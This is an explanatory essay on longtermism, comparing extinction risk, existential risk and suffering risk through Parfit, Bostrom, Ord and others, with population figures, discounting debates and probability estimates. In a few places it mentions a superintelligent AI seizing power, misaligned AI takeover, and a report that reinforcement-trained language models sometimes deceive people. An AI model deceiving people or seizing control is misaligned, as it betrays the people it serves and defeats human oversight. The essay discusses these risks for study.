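# Human extinction and large-scale suffering: the two threats behind longtermism

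## What are longtermism, extinction risk and suffering risk?

Longtermism is the moral view that improving the long-term future is a key priority of our time. "Long-term" means at least a century from now, and often millions of years. Most of its advocates are philosophers and researchers in or near effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. They usually base their case on two dangers, that humanity might die out early and that it might instead survive, spread, and build things that cause more suffering than has ever existed on Earth.

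The literature uses three terms that are easy to confuse: extinction risk, suffering risk, and existential risk, a broader term that overlaps with the other two.

### The three premises

Longtermism rests on three claims: future people matter, there may be very many of them, and people alive today can affect how their lives go, or whether they live at all.

The claim that future people count means that a joy or a pain matters equally whenever it occurs. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) give an example in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*. Suppose you could save either one person from torture in ten years or two people from the same torture in a hundred years, and the choice had no other effects. They think it is clear that you should save the two. The claim rules out a "pure time preference", which gives later lives less weight just because they are later. Economists often assume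 a rate of about 1.5% a year, which compounds, so that a person living 500 years from now counts for less than a thousandth of a person living today. The claim still allows people to care more about their own children or their own society.

If ten billion people live in each century, a hundred billion will live over the next ten centuries, compared with roughly eight billion alive now. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, and the argument requires only a real chance that humanity will last that long.

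Affecting those lives is hard, and Greaves and colleagues grant that the long-run value of many actions is difficult to predict. But they suggest that the world may have states that, once reached, persist for a very long time, much as a golf ball rolling back and forth on a windy green stays put once it drops into a hole. Longtermists call such a state a lock-in. Extinction is the clearest example, and other candidates include a permanent world government or a lasting settlement of who owns the resources of space. If people today can change the odds of reaching one such state rather than another, they can influence the far future without foreseeing it in detail.

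William MacAskill, the philosopher who proposed the word "longtermism", distinguishes a plain version of the view from a strong one. On the plain version, positively influencing the long-term future is *a* key moral priority, while on strong longtermism it is *the* key moral priority. Someone who holds the plain view can also think that ending poverty matters just as much, whereas a strong longtermist thinks long-run effects come first, at least when the stakes are high.

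The wording of the strong view has changed over time. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), described impact on the far future as the most important feature of our actions today. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research group Forethought, restricts the claim to the most important decisions made today. The restricted version is easier to defend because it doesn't cover everyday choices, such as what to have for lunch.

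Nobody knows which future will happen, so longtermists mostly compare actions by their expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Greaves and colleagues give the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300. Its expected value is 0.01 × £300, or £3. The ticket will almost certainly pay nothing, and all of its expected value comes from the small chance of winning. Longtermist calculations can be similar, with most of the expected value coming from unlikely but enormous futures. Some critics of strong longtermism object to the method itself.

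### Extinction risk and existential risk

Extinction risk is the probability that humanity dies out within a stated period, such as a century. The definition needs a period because the universe will eventually run out of usable energy, so the probability of extinction over a long enough time is 100%.

Existential risk is broader than extinction risk. Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002) for a risk that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013, Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, revised the definition so that the extinction has to be premature and the lost potential has to be for desirable development. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, shortened the definition in his book *The Precipice* (2020) to a risk that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". *What is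 existential security* explains that this could mean extinction, a collapse with no recovery, or a dystopia with no way out.

Bostrom's 2002 paper sorts the outcomes into four classes with names out of T. S. Eliot:

- **Bangs:** intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster.
- **Crunches:** human life goes on, but something permanently stops it from developing into a far more advanced form.
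- **Shrieks:** an advanced civilisation arises, but it realises only a narrow band of what would have been possible and desirable.
- **Whimpers:** an advanced civilisation arises and then gradually, irreversibly loses nearly everything worth valuing.

Only bangs have to involve extinction, but Bostrom requires all four to be permanent. A Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would be extremely horrible, but it would not count, because humanity could eventually recover. A repressive world government that never fell would count as a shriek.

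Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives two reasons not to talk only about extinction. First, the human species could disappear without anything terrible happening, if our descendants evolved into a different species with intelligence and rich lives. Second, some disasters seem about as bad as extinction even though people survive them, such as a nuclear war or pandemic that permanently leaves a small population at subsistence level, or an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds a case in which a superintelligent AI seizes power and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves some humans much as humans conserve giant pandas.

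### Suffering risk

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor thought that Bostrom's definition grouped together two very different things, the loss of a good future and the arrival of a hellish one. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), they defined suffering risks, or s-risks, separately as risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". "Significant" means relative to the amount of future suffering that one should expect and that people can influence. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* keeps the same wording.

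Other introductions define an s-risk as a risk of far more suffering than has occurred on Earth so far. This definition is simpler, and its threshold is very high, because past suffering includes every war and famine and, if animals count, hundreds of millions of years of hunger, disease and predation. That is why people who work on s-risks think mainly about future technology: space settlement, powerful AI, and digital minds, which are computer systems that have experiences, if such systems are possible.

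In the simplest cases, extinction risks and s-risks differ sharply, because extinction would end humanity's future, while an s-risk threatens a future full of suffering. But an outcome can belong to several categories at once, or to fewer than one might expect.

| Outcome | Extinction | Existential catastrophe | Suffering on the s-risk scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity dies out this century and nothing replaces it | Yes | Yes | No |
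| A world tyranny lasts for good; life is drab and unfree, without mass suffering | No | Yes | No |
| Civilisation spreads through space and most of its inhabitants live in permanent misery | No | Yes | Yes |
| An AI kills everyone, then creates vast numbers of suffering digital minds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10²⁵ beings suffer in a future that also holds 10³⁵ happy ones | No | No | Yes |
| A world tyranny falls after ten years | No | No | No |

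The table's classification of permanent tyranny depends on the qualifying clause in that entry. A regime that ran torture camps for a few million years could also pass the s-risk threshold.

The row with the very large numbers, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a future with one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally would call that future extremely good. Yet it would contain more than a million billion times as many unhappy beings as there are people alive today. A future can therefore contain an s-risk-sized disaster and still be good on the whole by some people's values, and people who agree about the facts of such a future can disagree completely about whether to want it.

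In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill classifies efforts to improve the future less by the disaster they address than by what they aim to change. He distinguishes making civilisation last longer from making it better while it lasts. Preventing extinction is about how long civilisation lasts, while preventing s-risks or a permanent tyranny is mostly about how good it is.

More recently MacAskill has redrawn the line. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), "Surviving" means avoiding any future of roughly zero value, so a takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) now sits beside extinction even if some humans live through it. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* turns the division into a small formula:

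value of the future = chance of Surviving × value of the future if we do survive

MacAskill calls the right-hand factor "Flourishing". As with a lottery ticket that has a single prize, the formula multiplies the chance of surviving by the expected value of surviving. S-risks could make that value negative, because if extinction scores about zero, a future dominated by misery scores less than zero. If the expected value of survival were negative, a better chance of surviving would lower the total.

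### Three views about future people

Almost everyone agrees that it would be terrible for eight billion people to die. People disagree about whether extinction would also be bad because it would prevent future people from existing. Three families of views on this question are common.

The total view holds that an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, so adding happy lives is good in itself. Greaves notes that it follows quite naturally from this view that early extinction would be enormously bad.

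On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Greaves and colleagues summarize this as caring about "making lives good but not about making good lives". Someone who would have been happy but never comes into existence has lost nothing. Extinction is therefore bad for the people it kills, but it is much less clear that the absence of later generations makes it worse.

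Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that give reducing suffering special priority over creating happiness, though they vary a lot in how much. The Center on Long-Term Risk uses the term "normative exchange rate" for the amount of happiness needed, by a given person's values, to counterbalance a given amount of suffering. At a rate of one to one, reducing suffering has no special priority. The higher the rate, the less desirable a large future seems, and someone who thinks no amount of happiness could make up for the worst suffering may dread it.

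These views have different implications for extinction, but they matter much less to whether to be a longtermist. Someone who gives no weight to creating happy people can still care intensely about whether the people of the year 3000, who will exist in any case, live in freedom or in torment.

### Where the terms came from

Concern about extinction as a distinct moral problem grew out of the threat of nuclear war. The journalist Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) discussed at length what a nuclear war would do to the generations it prevented from being born. Two years later, in *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills nearly everyone with one that kills everyone, and argued that killing the last survivors would account for most of the harm. Bostrom's 2002 paper extended the subject beyond nuclear war to engineered viruses, badly programmed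 superintelligence and many other threats, and in 2003 he published estimates of how many lives a settled universe could hold. Research centres followed at Oxford in 2005 and Cambridge in 2012.

Concern about vast future suffering developed separately, out of concern for animals. Brian Tomasik, an American essayist who worked as a programmer at Microsoft, started a website about reducing suffering in 2006 and wrote at length about the misery of wild animals, including insects. In 2013 Tomasik left Microsoft and co-founded the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk. Tomasik's essay *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, from the same year, argued that space settlement could multiply suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk credits the essay with essentially coining the term for s-risks.

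The word "longtermism" is newer than either body of work. Until 2017 the usual label was something like "people interested in x-risk (existential risk) reduction". MacAskill disliked this label because it was jargon, a double negative, and picked out the wrong people. It included those who wanted to prevent extinction purely for the sake of people alive today, and left out those who cared about the far future but wanted to improve its values or institutions. MacAskill proposed "longtermism" in October 2017, and the word caught on.

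Longtermism was originally defined as the strong view that the value of what we do depends most on its effects on the very long-run future. MacAskill later used the word on its own for the milder view, partly because more people would accept that view, and partly by analogy with environmentalists, who do not have to think that the environment matters more than everything else. The milder sense has stuck, and Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) still use it in the academic collection *Essays on Longtermism*.

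Some philosophers now treat extinction and vast suffering as a single problem. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, considers them together partly because a measure that reduces one risk may increase the other.

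## Why is human extinction judged worse than a disaster that leaves survivors?

The best-known answer comes from the closing pages of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost anyone would rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was "very much greater" than the difference between the first and second. He expected most people to think the opposite, since a war that kills 99% already causes nearly all the deaths.

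Parfit judged the loss of the last 1% of people to be worse than the loss of the other 99% because it would also end humanity's future. The number of deaths can't explain this judgment, since the other 99% is 99 times as many people. With today's population, the last 1% would be about 80 million people, enough to rebuild and have descendants for as long as the Earth is habitable. That should be a billion years. If that time were a day, the few thousand years of civilisation so far would fit into a fraction of a second.

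This assumes that the survivors would probably rebuild. If they had only an even chance, the war that kills 99% would already destroy half of the expected future, and killing the survivors would destroy the other half. The war would then do slightly more harm than killing the survivors, because it also causes most of the deaths. So Parfit's claim holds only if the odds of recovery are better than even.

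Parfit expected both classical utilitarians and some non-utilitarians to agree with him. The utilitarians would point to the happiness that future people would have had. The others care little about the sum of happiness and a lot about science, art and progress towards a just world. They would say that humanity's highest achievements in all three probably lie in future centuries.

Thirty-five years later, *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. Its middle outcome was a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, instead of Parfit's 99%. This should have made Parfit's answer easier to give, since the step from catastrophe to extinction now included a fifth of humanity and the survivors would be more likely to recover. But among participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23% of a British sample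 and 19% of an American one thought that step was the bigger one. Among Oxford students it was 37%.

The researchers suspected that people were thinking about the victims and forgetting the future, so they varied the story:

| Version of the story | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophe sterilises people without killing them | 47% | 29% |
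| Reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants live in a lasting utopia | 77% | 67% |

*Share who thought the step to total extinction was the bigger one.*

All of these increases were statistically significant except the American one for sterilisation. Parfit was right about what most people say when nobody prompts them, and they say it partly because they don't think about the long run. But even when reminded of the long run, half or more of the participants still disagreed with him. A clear majority agreed only when told that the future would be a utopia. Whether future lives would be good at all is a separate dispute.

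### How many lives are at stake?

The population figures that longtermists use come mostly from two papers by Bostrom. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimated what humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) added an estimate of the future population if humanity never leaves Earth, and a much larger one if it settles all the space it could reach.

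| Who is counted | Assumptions | Number of lives |
|---|---|---|
| People on Earth only (2013) | A billion people at any time, for a billion years, each living about a century | 10¹⁶ in total |
| People in our supercluster of galaxies (2003) | 10¹³ stars, with ten billion people around each | 10²³ at any one time |
| Digital minds in our supercluster (2003) | 10¹³ stars, each powering 10⁴² computer operations a second; 10¹⁷ operations a second per mind | 10³⁸ per century |
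| Digital minds in all reachable space (2013) | Advanced computers running on the resources of every galaxy within reach | 10⁵² in total |

Bostrom calculated the 2003 figures for digital minds by multiplying the number of stars by the computing power each could support, which gave 10⁵⁵ operations a second. He then divided this by the number needed to simulate one human brain, which gave 10³⁸ minds. He had to assume that a simulated brain would have experiences, that its life would be worth living, and that computers on this scale are possible. The Earth-only figure doesn't depend on the assumptions about technology, but it does assume that humanity will last about as long as the planet stays habitable.

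On these numbers, every second of delay in settling the supercluster means more than ten trillion fewer lives, even if all the settlers are biological. Bostrom still concluded that a utilitarian should put safety far ahead of speed when developing technology. People today can change the date of settlement by years or perhaps decades, while galaxies last for billions of years. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so lowering the risk of never settling space by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

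Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the value lost when humanity's expansion is delayed. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Astronomical waste* notes that writers who use the phrase to argue for longtermism now usually mean the value lost if humanity never expands, for example because an asteroid wipes it out.

Bostrom's 2013 paper also worked out the value of a tiny cut in risk using the lowest figure in the table. Suppose that someone could reduce the probability of extinction by one-millionth of one percentage point, which is one chance in a hundred million, or 10⁻⁸. The expected number of future lives saved is:

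10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

That is a hundred million lives. Suppose a charity could use the same money to save a thousand children from malaria. Spending the money on preventing extinction would match this if it lowered the risk by only 1,000 ÷ 10¹⁶, or one in ten trillion.

The arithmetic is correct, but nobody could measure a one-in-ten-trillion change in risk, or even be sure that a project had reduced the risk rather than increased it. Also, 10¹⁶ is a good estimate of what is at stake only if humanity would otherwise be likely to last a billion years, and the philosopher David Thorstad disputes that it would.

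The same cut in risk is worth a hundred million lives when future people are included. Counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today reduces that to 80 (8 billion × 10⁻⁸).

### Do lives that never begin count?

On the total view, the lives that extinction would prevent count in full. The best-known problem with this view is what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. A large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would have more total well-being than ten billion people with excellent lives. The total view therefore implies that the larger population is the better outcome, a conclusion Parfit thought had to be wrong.

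One alternative he explored limits how much extra happiness can improve the world within any one period. A world of ten billion people has roughly reached that limit. Because the limit applies to each period separately, every century without people is still a serious loss. But once the Earth is full, filling the galaxies too adds almost nothing to the value of any one period. Someone who holds this view can think that extinction would be a disaster on roughly the scale of Bostrom's Earth-only figure, and ignore the larger ones.

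Suffering is a problem for the capped view. Parfit imagined two hells. In one, ten people suffer agony for fifty years; in the other, ten million people suffer equally badly for fifty years minus a day. The second seems far worse, and it is very hard to believe that extra agony stops mattering once there is enough of it, so the badness of suffering should have no cap. But if only happiness is capped, a large enough population of extremely happy people who each sometimes suffer intensely is worse than ten billion people with ordinary lives. Parfit called this the Ridiculous Conclusion. He tried to avoid it by treating suffering differently when it occurs within a life worth living, but he ended the book without a theory that he thought handled every case.

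Person-affecting views avoid these sums. Bostrom reasoned that for a utilitarian with such a view, sudden extinction would be roughly on the scale of poverty, hunger and disease, because it would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each person alive. Preventing it would be very important but would not automatically come before everything else. It could still be an excellent use of money, since cutting the risk by one percentage point would save 80 million of today's people in expectation.

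Bostrom thought it unreasonable to give less than about a 1% chance that some people alive today will survive, through life extension or some other breakthrough, to enjoy the benefits of settling space. If those benefits would be enormous, even a person-affecting utilitarian has a very strong reason to prevent extinction. But such a person also has a reason to hurry, because people who die of old age in the meantime will miss out. On the total view, safety takes priority whenever it conflicts with speed, whereas this version of the person-affecting view requires balancing the danger of extinction against ordinary deaths from ageing.

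The main difficulty for person-affecting views is that almost any large policy changes who is born, because it affects who meets whom and when they have children. After a few centuries, there may be nobody alive who would have existed under a different policy. Parfit called this the Non-Identity Problem. Suppose an energy policy causes a nuclear catastrophe several centuries from now. Its victims would never have been born under the safer policy, so if their lives were worth living until the disaster, the risky policy was not worse for them. Yet almost everyone thinks it was a bad choice. A view that disregards the future lost to extinction because nobody will exist to miss it may have to disregard these victims too.

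A defender of the person-affecting approach could reply that being brought into existence can be good for someone. Parfit thought this was at least a reasonable belief. If having your life saved just after it started benefited you, it is odd to insist that having it started did not. This view doesn't require feeling sorry for people who never exist, since only those who do exist receive the benefit. But once starting a life counts as a benefit, adding up all the benefits leads back to the total view. Parfit noted that one could average the benefits instead, though he didn't find that plausible either.

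Many people have a different intuition, known as the asymmetry. They think a couple would have a strong reason not to have a child they knew would live in nothing but agony, but no duty to have one they knew would be happy. Parfit wanted a good theory to explain this.

The asymmetry can make extinction look better for the future than survival, even though it seems harmless when applied to one family. Suppose that one in ten thousand of the 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth would be so bad that it was not worth living, which makes a trillion miserable lives. If the happy lives give no reason for creating them, nothing outweighs that misery, no matter how happy everyone else would be. Extinction would still be terrible for the eight billion people it killed.

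Most people who believe in the asymmetry don't want to accept that conclusion. They could say that happy lives can cancel out miserable ones but add no value beyond that. A mostly happy future would then have a value of zero, which removes the argument for extinction but also leaves no reason to prevent it for the sake of future people.

### Does it matter when people live?

Even on the total view, Bostrom's figures depend on counting distant lives equally. If we instead apply a pure time preference of 1.5% a year, as the economist William Nordhaus has done, lives count for less the later they occur. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years are then worth about as much as a billion people living for 67 years without the discount. The total falls from 10¹⁶ century-long lives to about 670 million, and the cut in risk that was worth a hundred million lives is worth about seven. The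 calculation therefore depends as much on rejecting pure time preference as on accepting the total view.

Parfit made the best-known case against discounting future harms just because they are later. At a rate of 5% a year, he wrote, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. (The correct figure is about 300 million.) He argued that most of the usual reasons for discounting identify something that matters, but that it is never time itself. Predictions about the distant future are less reliable, so we should discount them for being uncertain. If later generations are richer, a given sum of money will benefit them less. Money can also earn interest, so if a policy will cause genetic deformities in twenty years, a small fund set aside now could grow large enough to compensate the victims. But if nobody will compensate them, that reason no longer applies, and a standard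 discount rate would still treat their deformities as less important.

He also compared time with space. Nobody thinks we should care less about the effects of our actions by some percentage for each yard of distance.

Non-utilitarians have also rejected pure time preference, including John Rawls, one of utilitarianism's most prominent critics. The economist Nicholas Stern kept a discount rate of 0.1% a year, but only to account for the chance that humanity goes extinct. Longtermists can accept that kind of discount because it reflects uncertainty about whether future people will exist.

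Economists worry that giving the future full weight may demand too much of people today. Kenneth Arrow calculated that, under certain assumptions, the present generation would have to save at least two-thirds of its income. Parfit replied that if there is a limit to what one generation must sacrifice, we should say so directly rather than discount the future. With a discount rate, we would prevent a small disaster soon instead of a huge one later, even when preventing the huge one required no extra sacrifice.

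Mogensen (2019) defends discounting in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿?* (𝛿 is the rate of pure time preference). The argument starts from the fact that people may care more about their own families than about strangers without thinking that strangers matter less. The next generation are our children, the one after that our grandchildren, and the relationship weakens with each generation. Parfit had argued that this kind of partiality doesn't apply to causing serious harm. Mogensen finds that hard to believe, since most people would think it much worse to divert a runaway trolley towards their own child than towards a stranger.

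One problem is that future people are not all *my* descendants. Mogensen answers by asking what humanity should do as a group. Suppose two parents can save two of three drowning children, but only by working together. Each has a child in the water, and the third child is a stranger to both. Neither parent has any special reason to save the other's child, but together they have most reason to save their own two. In the same way, everyone alive today may together have a reason to favour the next generation over later ones, because its members are the group's children.

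But family ties can't justify discounting people to almost nothing, because our distant descendants should count for at least as much as strangers living now. Mogensen concludes that their weight should probably never fall below about 1/500. Applying that weight to all 10¹⁶ future lives still leaves the equivalent of 2 × 10¹³ lives. The cut in risk from the earlier example is then worth 200,000 lives instead of a hundred million. Mogensen recognises that large future populations could still dominate the calculation. So the argument seems to support some partiality towards the near future but to give little reason for ignoring the far future.

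### Reasons to survive that don't depend on the total view

The simplest reason to prevent extinction is that it would kill everyone alive, which is enough to take the risk seriously. But this doesn't support Parfit's comparison, because a war that killed 99% of people would cause nearly as many deaths. To explain why the last 1% matters so much without adding up future happiness, one needs a reason that applies only when nobody is left. One such reason is that extinction would end the achievements that Parfit's second group cared about.

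Ord gives another reason in *The Precipice*. People alive today inherited their languages, crops, science and institutions from thousands of earlier generations. They can't repay the dead, but they can look after what they received, improve it and pass it on. The survivors of a terrible war could still do this. If everyone dies, the inheritance is lost. It is hard to say how strong a duty to the dead can be, or whether it could justify very large sacrifices, but the argument doesn't depend on the claim that creating happy people is good in itself.

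The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that the value we find in our own lives depends on there being people after us. In one of his scenarios, you know that you will live to a normal old age but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after your death. In another, everyone has become infertile, so nobody dies early but no more children are born. Scheffler thinks that many activities would then seem pointless, such as spending decades looking for a cure for cancer that would arrive too late for anyone to use. Even art and scholarship might lose much of their appeal.

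Scheffler's reason supports Parfit's comparison, because even a war that killed 99% of people would leave survivors to carry on our work. But it may be a reason to want only enough generations to finish what we have started, not a billion years of them.

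## What probabilities of extinction do longtermists cite, and what supports them?

Longtermists most often cite Ord's estimate, in *The Precipice*, of a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Other writers have published figures from about 1% to 50%. People often quote these estimates side by side, although they describe different events over different periods.

In *The End of the World* (1996), the philosopher John Leslie gave humanity a 30% chance of dying out within five centuries. Bostrom gave no time frame in his 2002 paper, but called it misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%. Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, wrote in *Our Final Century* (2003) that our present civilisation had at best an even chance of lasting until 2100. The Stern Review (2006), a report for the British government on the economics of climate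 change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. MacAskill suggested about 1% for this century in a 2020 interview.

| Source | Event | Period | Estimate | Per century | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie (1996) | Extinction | Five centuries | 30% | About 7% | Judgement, after a survey of dangers and a statistical argument |
| Bostrom (2002) | Existential disaster | None stated | At least 25% | Unknown | Judgement, after a survey of dangers |
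| Rees (2003) | End of present civilisation | To 2100 | At least 50% | About 50% | Judgement, mainly about new technology |
| Stern Review (2006) | Extinction | One year | 0.1% | 9.5% | Assumption used to set a discount rate |
| MacAskill (2020) | Existential catastrophe | This century | About 1% | About 1% | Judgement |
| Ord (2020) | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 1 in 6 | 17% | Judgements about each cause, combined |

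Only Leslie's and the Stern Review's figures are probabilities of extinction. Rees was writing about the collapse of civilisation, which could leave hundreds of millions of survivors. But *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving* (Yetman, 2026) retold his prediction as even odds that "we'd survive the century". In a lecture on the Australian Treasury's website (2026), the politician Andrew Leigh also presented Ord's one in six as the odds of extinction, which he defined as the complete loss of our species.

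The periods are easier to sort out than the events. Suppose the risk in each period is p. The chance of getting through one period is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. So the chance of a catastrophe at some point is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The Stern Review's 0.1% annual risk of extinction compounds to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5% a century. Leslie's 30% risk over five centuries is equivalent to a constant risk of about 7% a century, since (1 − 0.07)⁵ ≈ 0.7. Leslie's estimate is therefore lower than the Stern Review's.

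The formula assumes a constant risk, which may be wrong. Ord's one in six would compound to about 60% over five centuries, but he doesn't predict that, because he thinks humanity will either reduce the risk within a few centuries or succumb to it.

### Ord's one in six

Ord's estimate gets the most attention partly because he published a figure for each cause.

| Cause | Chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years |
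|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen man-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other man-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All other natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

If these risks are independent, multiplying the chances of avoiding each one gives about an 82% chance of avoiding them all. The chance that at least one occurs is about 18%, close to one in six. AI accounts for more than half of that, and leaving it out lowers the total to about 9%.

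These figures cover permanent collapse and dystopia as well as extinction, and the table doesn't show how much of the total is extinction. The entry for other man-made risks, for example, includes dystopian scenarios along with nanotechnology, aliens, radical scientific experiments and microbes brought back from other planets. Ord expected people to take the risks more seriously as those risks grew, and his figures allow for this. He would have given higher numbers if he had assumed that nobody would change course.

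Ord warned that each figure "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". The total would be about 6% if every figure were three times too high, and about 47% if every figure were three times too low. Even so, Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, found a factor of three surprisingly precise for a subject like this. Aird also couldn't tell whether the one in ten for "unaligned AI" included all the AI threats Ord mentioned. Ord wrote mostly about an AI system seizing control, but also mentioned a slow slide into an AI-controlled future and deliberate misuse by people.

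In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reviewed four of the causes and said whether the risks had risen or fallen. He declined to give new numbers because he had rounded his original estimates, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and thought none of them had changed that much.

Climate risk had fallen, partly because emissions were heading for the lower part of the range that scientists had considered. The IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, had also narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Most of the existential risk had come from the extreme cases, which now looked less likely.

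Nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in 2026, and work on nuclear peace had lost a foundation that supplied about 45% of its funding. Ord had kept his original figure low because there was no known scientific mechanism by which a war with existing arsenals could cause human extinction, but he now expected the arsenals to grow.

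Developments in pandemic and AI risk were mixed. Several Covid vaccines were ready within a year, which almost nobody had expected, but governments spent little on preparing for the next pandemic, and AI was making it easier to learn how to build a biological weapon. Ord had written the book with game-playing agents in mind, whereas the leading AI systems of 2024 were language models, which were trained on a great deal of text about human values and were not inherently agents. Governments had also started to pay attention to AI, but the largest companies in the world were now racing each other to develop it.

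One of those reasons for comfort no longer holds. In the podcast episode *Toby Ord: Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord described how reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, had led language models to pursue goals and sometimes to deceive people.

### What survival so far says about natural risks

The best-supported figure in Ord's table, the one for natural risks, is also one of the smallest. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars have threatened humans throughout our history, so the length of time we have survived limits how high the risk of extinction from them can be. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculated this limit in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*.

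They assume that the extinction rate, μ, is the same every year. The chance of surviving for t years is then e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. Suppose that μ were 0.000069, or roughly 1 in 14,000 a year. The chance of lasting this long would be:

e^(−0.000069 × 200,000) = e^(−13.8) ≈ one in a million

So we can be almost certain that the natural rate is lower than that. A less strict test, which excludes only rates that would have given humanity less than a 10% chance of lasting this long, puts the limit at 1 in 87,000 a year. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers it to 1 in 870,000. Over a century, the three limits come to about 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.01%. Ord's figure for natural risks, 1 in 10,000, is close to the lowest.

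This method has an advantage over adding up known hazards one at a time, because it includes natural dangers that nobody has discovered yet.

The Stern Review's rate of 0.1% a year fails the test, because it would give humans about a one in 10⁸⁷ chance of surviving for 200,000 years. The Review said that its figure seemed high, and that it would be remarkable that humans were still here if the same rate had applied in the past. If extinction is that likely now, nearly all of the danger must be new.

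Judging extinction risk from our past survival is a problem because only survivors can do it. If a species needs 200,000 years to produce scientists, all its scientists will look back on at least 200,000 years of survival, no matter how dangerous those years were. Our long history might therefore be luck rather than evidence that the risk was low.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if the world were very dangerous, the species that survived long enough to produce scientists would have short histories. Suppose a species usually goes extinct within about a thousand years, while developing science takes a million years on average but can happen at any time. Most species would die out first. The few that produced scientists would have done so unusually early, typically after about a thousand years, so their scientists would find a much shorter history than our 200,000 years. In the simplest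 version of the model, survivorship bias weakens the limits by less than a factor of two, however slowly science tends to develop.

The reply doesn't work if the step always takes the same amount of time, but the researchers think this is implausible. If species typically lasted 10,000 years, the odds of one lasting 200,000 would be worse than one in a hundred million. Anyone who believes humanity was that lucky should accept at least a tiny chance of science developing early. There is also some evidence that the timing could have varied. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before similar behaviour became widespread in Europe.

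Other species provide a check that doesn't depend on human survival. The highest fossil estimate for mammals is about 1.8 extinctions per million species each year, far below the limit. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. One hazard, eruptions of more than a thousand cubic kilometres of material, may occur every 17,000 years, which is more often than the strictest limit allows for extinction. But people in South Africa thrived both before and after the worst eruption of the last two million years, about 74,000 years ago.

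### Risks without a track record

The limit holds only for dangers that have stayed the same or become smaller. It may not hold even for natural diseases, because air travel can now spread an outbreak that would once have died out locally. Ord puts natural pandemics in his chapter on future risks for much the same reason.

The record for nuclear weapons is only 81 years long. With the less strict test, the same calculation excludes only extinction rates above about 2.8% a year, which is more than 90% a century. Survival since 1945 is therefore compatible with a nuclear risk anywhere from almost zero to several times Ord's total for all causes.

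Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think man-made risks are probably greater than natural ones. They point to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand leads to extinction, the lower of those odds implies an extinction risk of about 1 in 3,000 that year, more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the risk from all natural causes. This result depends on the one-in-a-thousand figure, which is an assumption.

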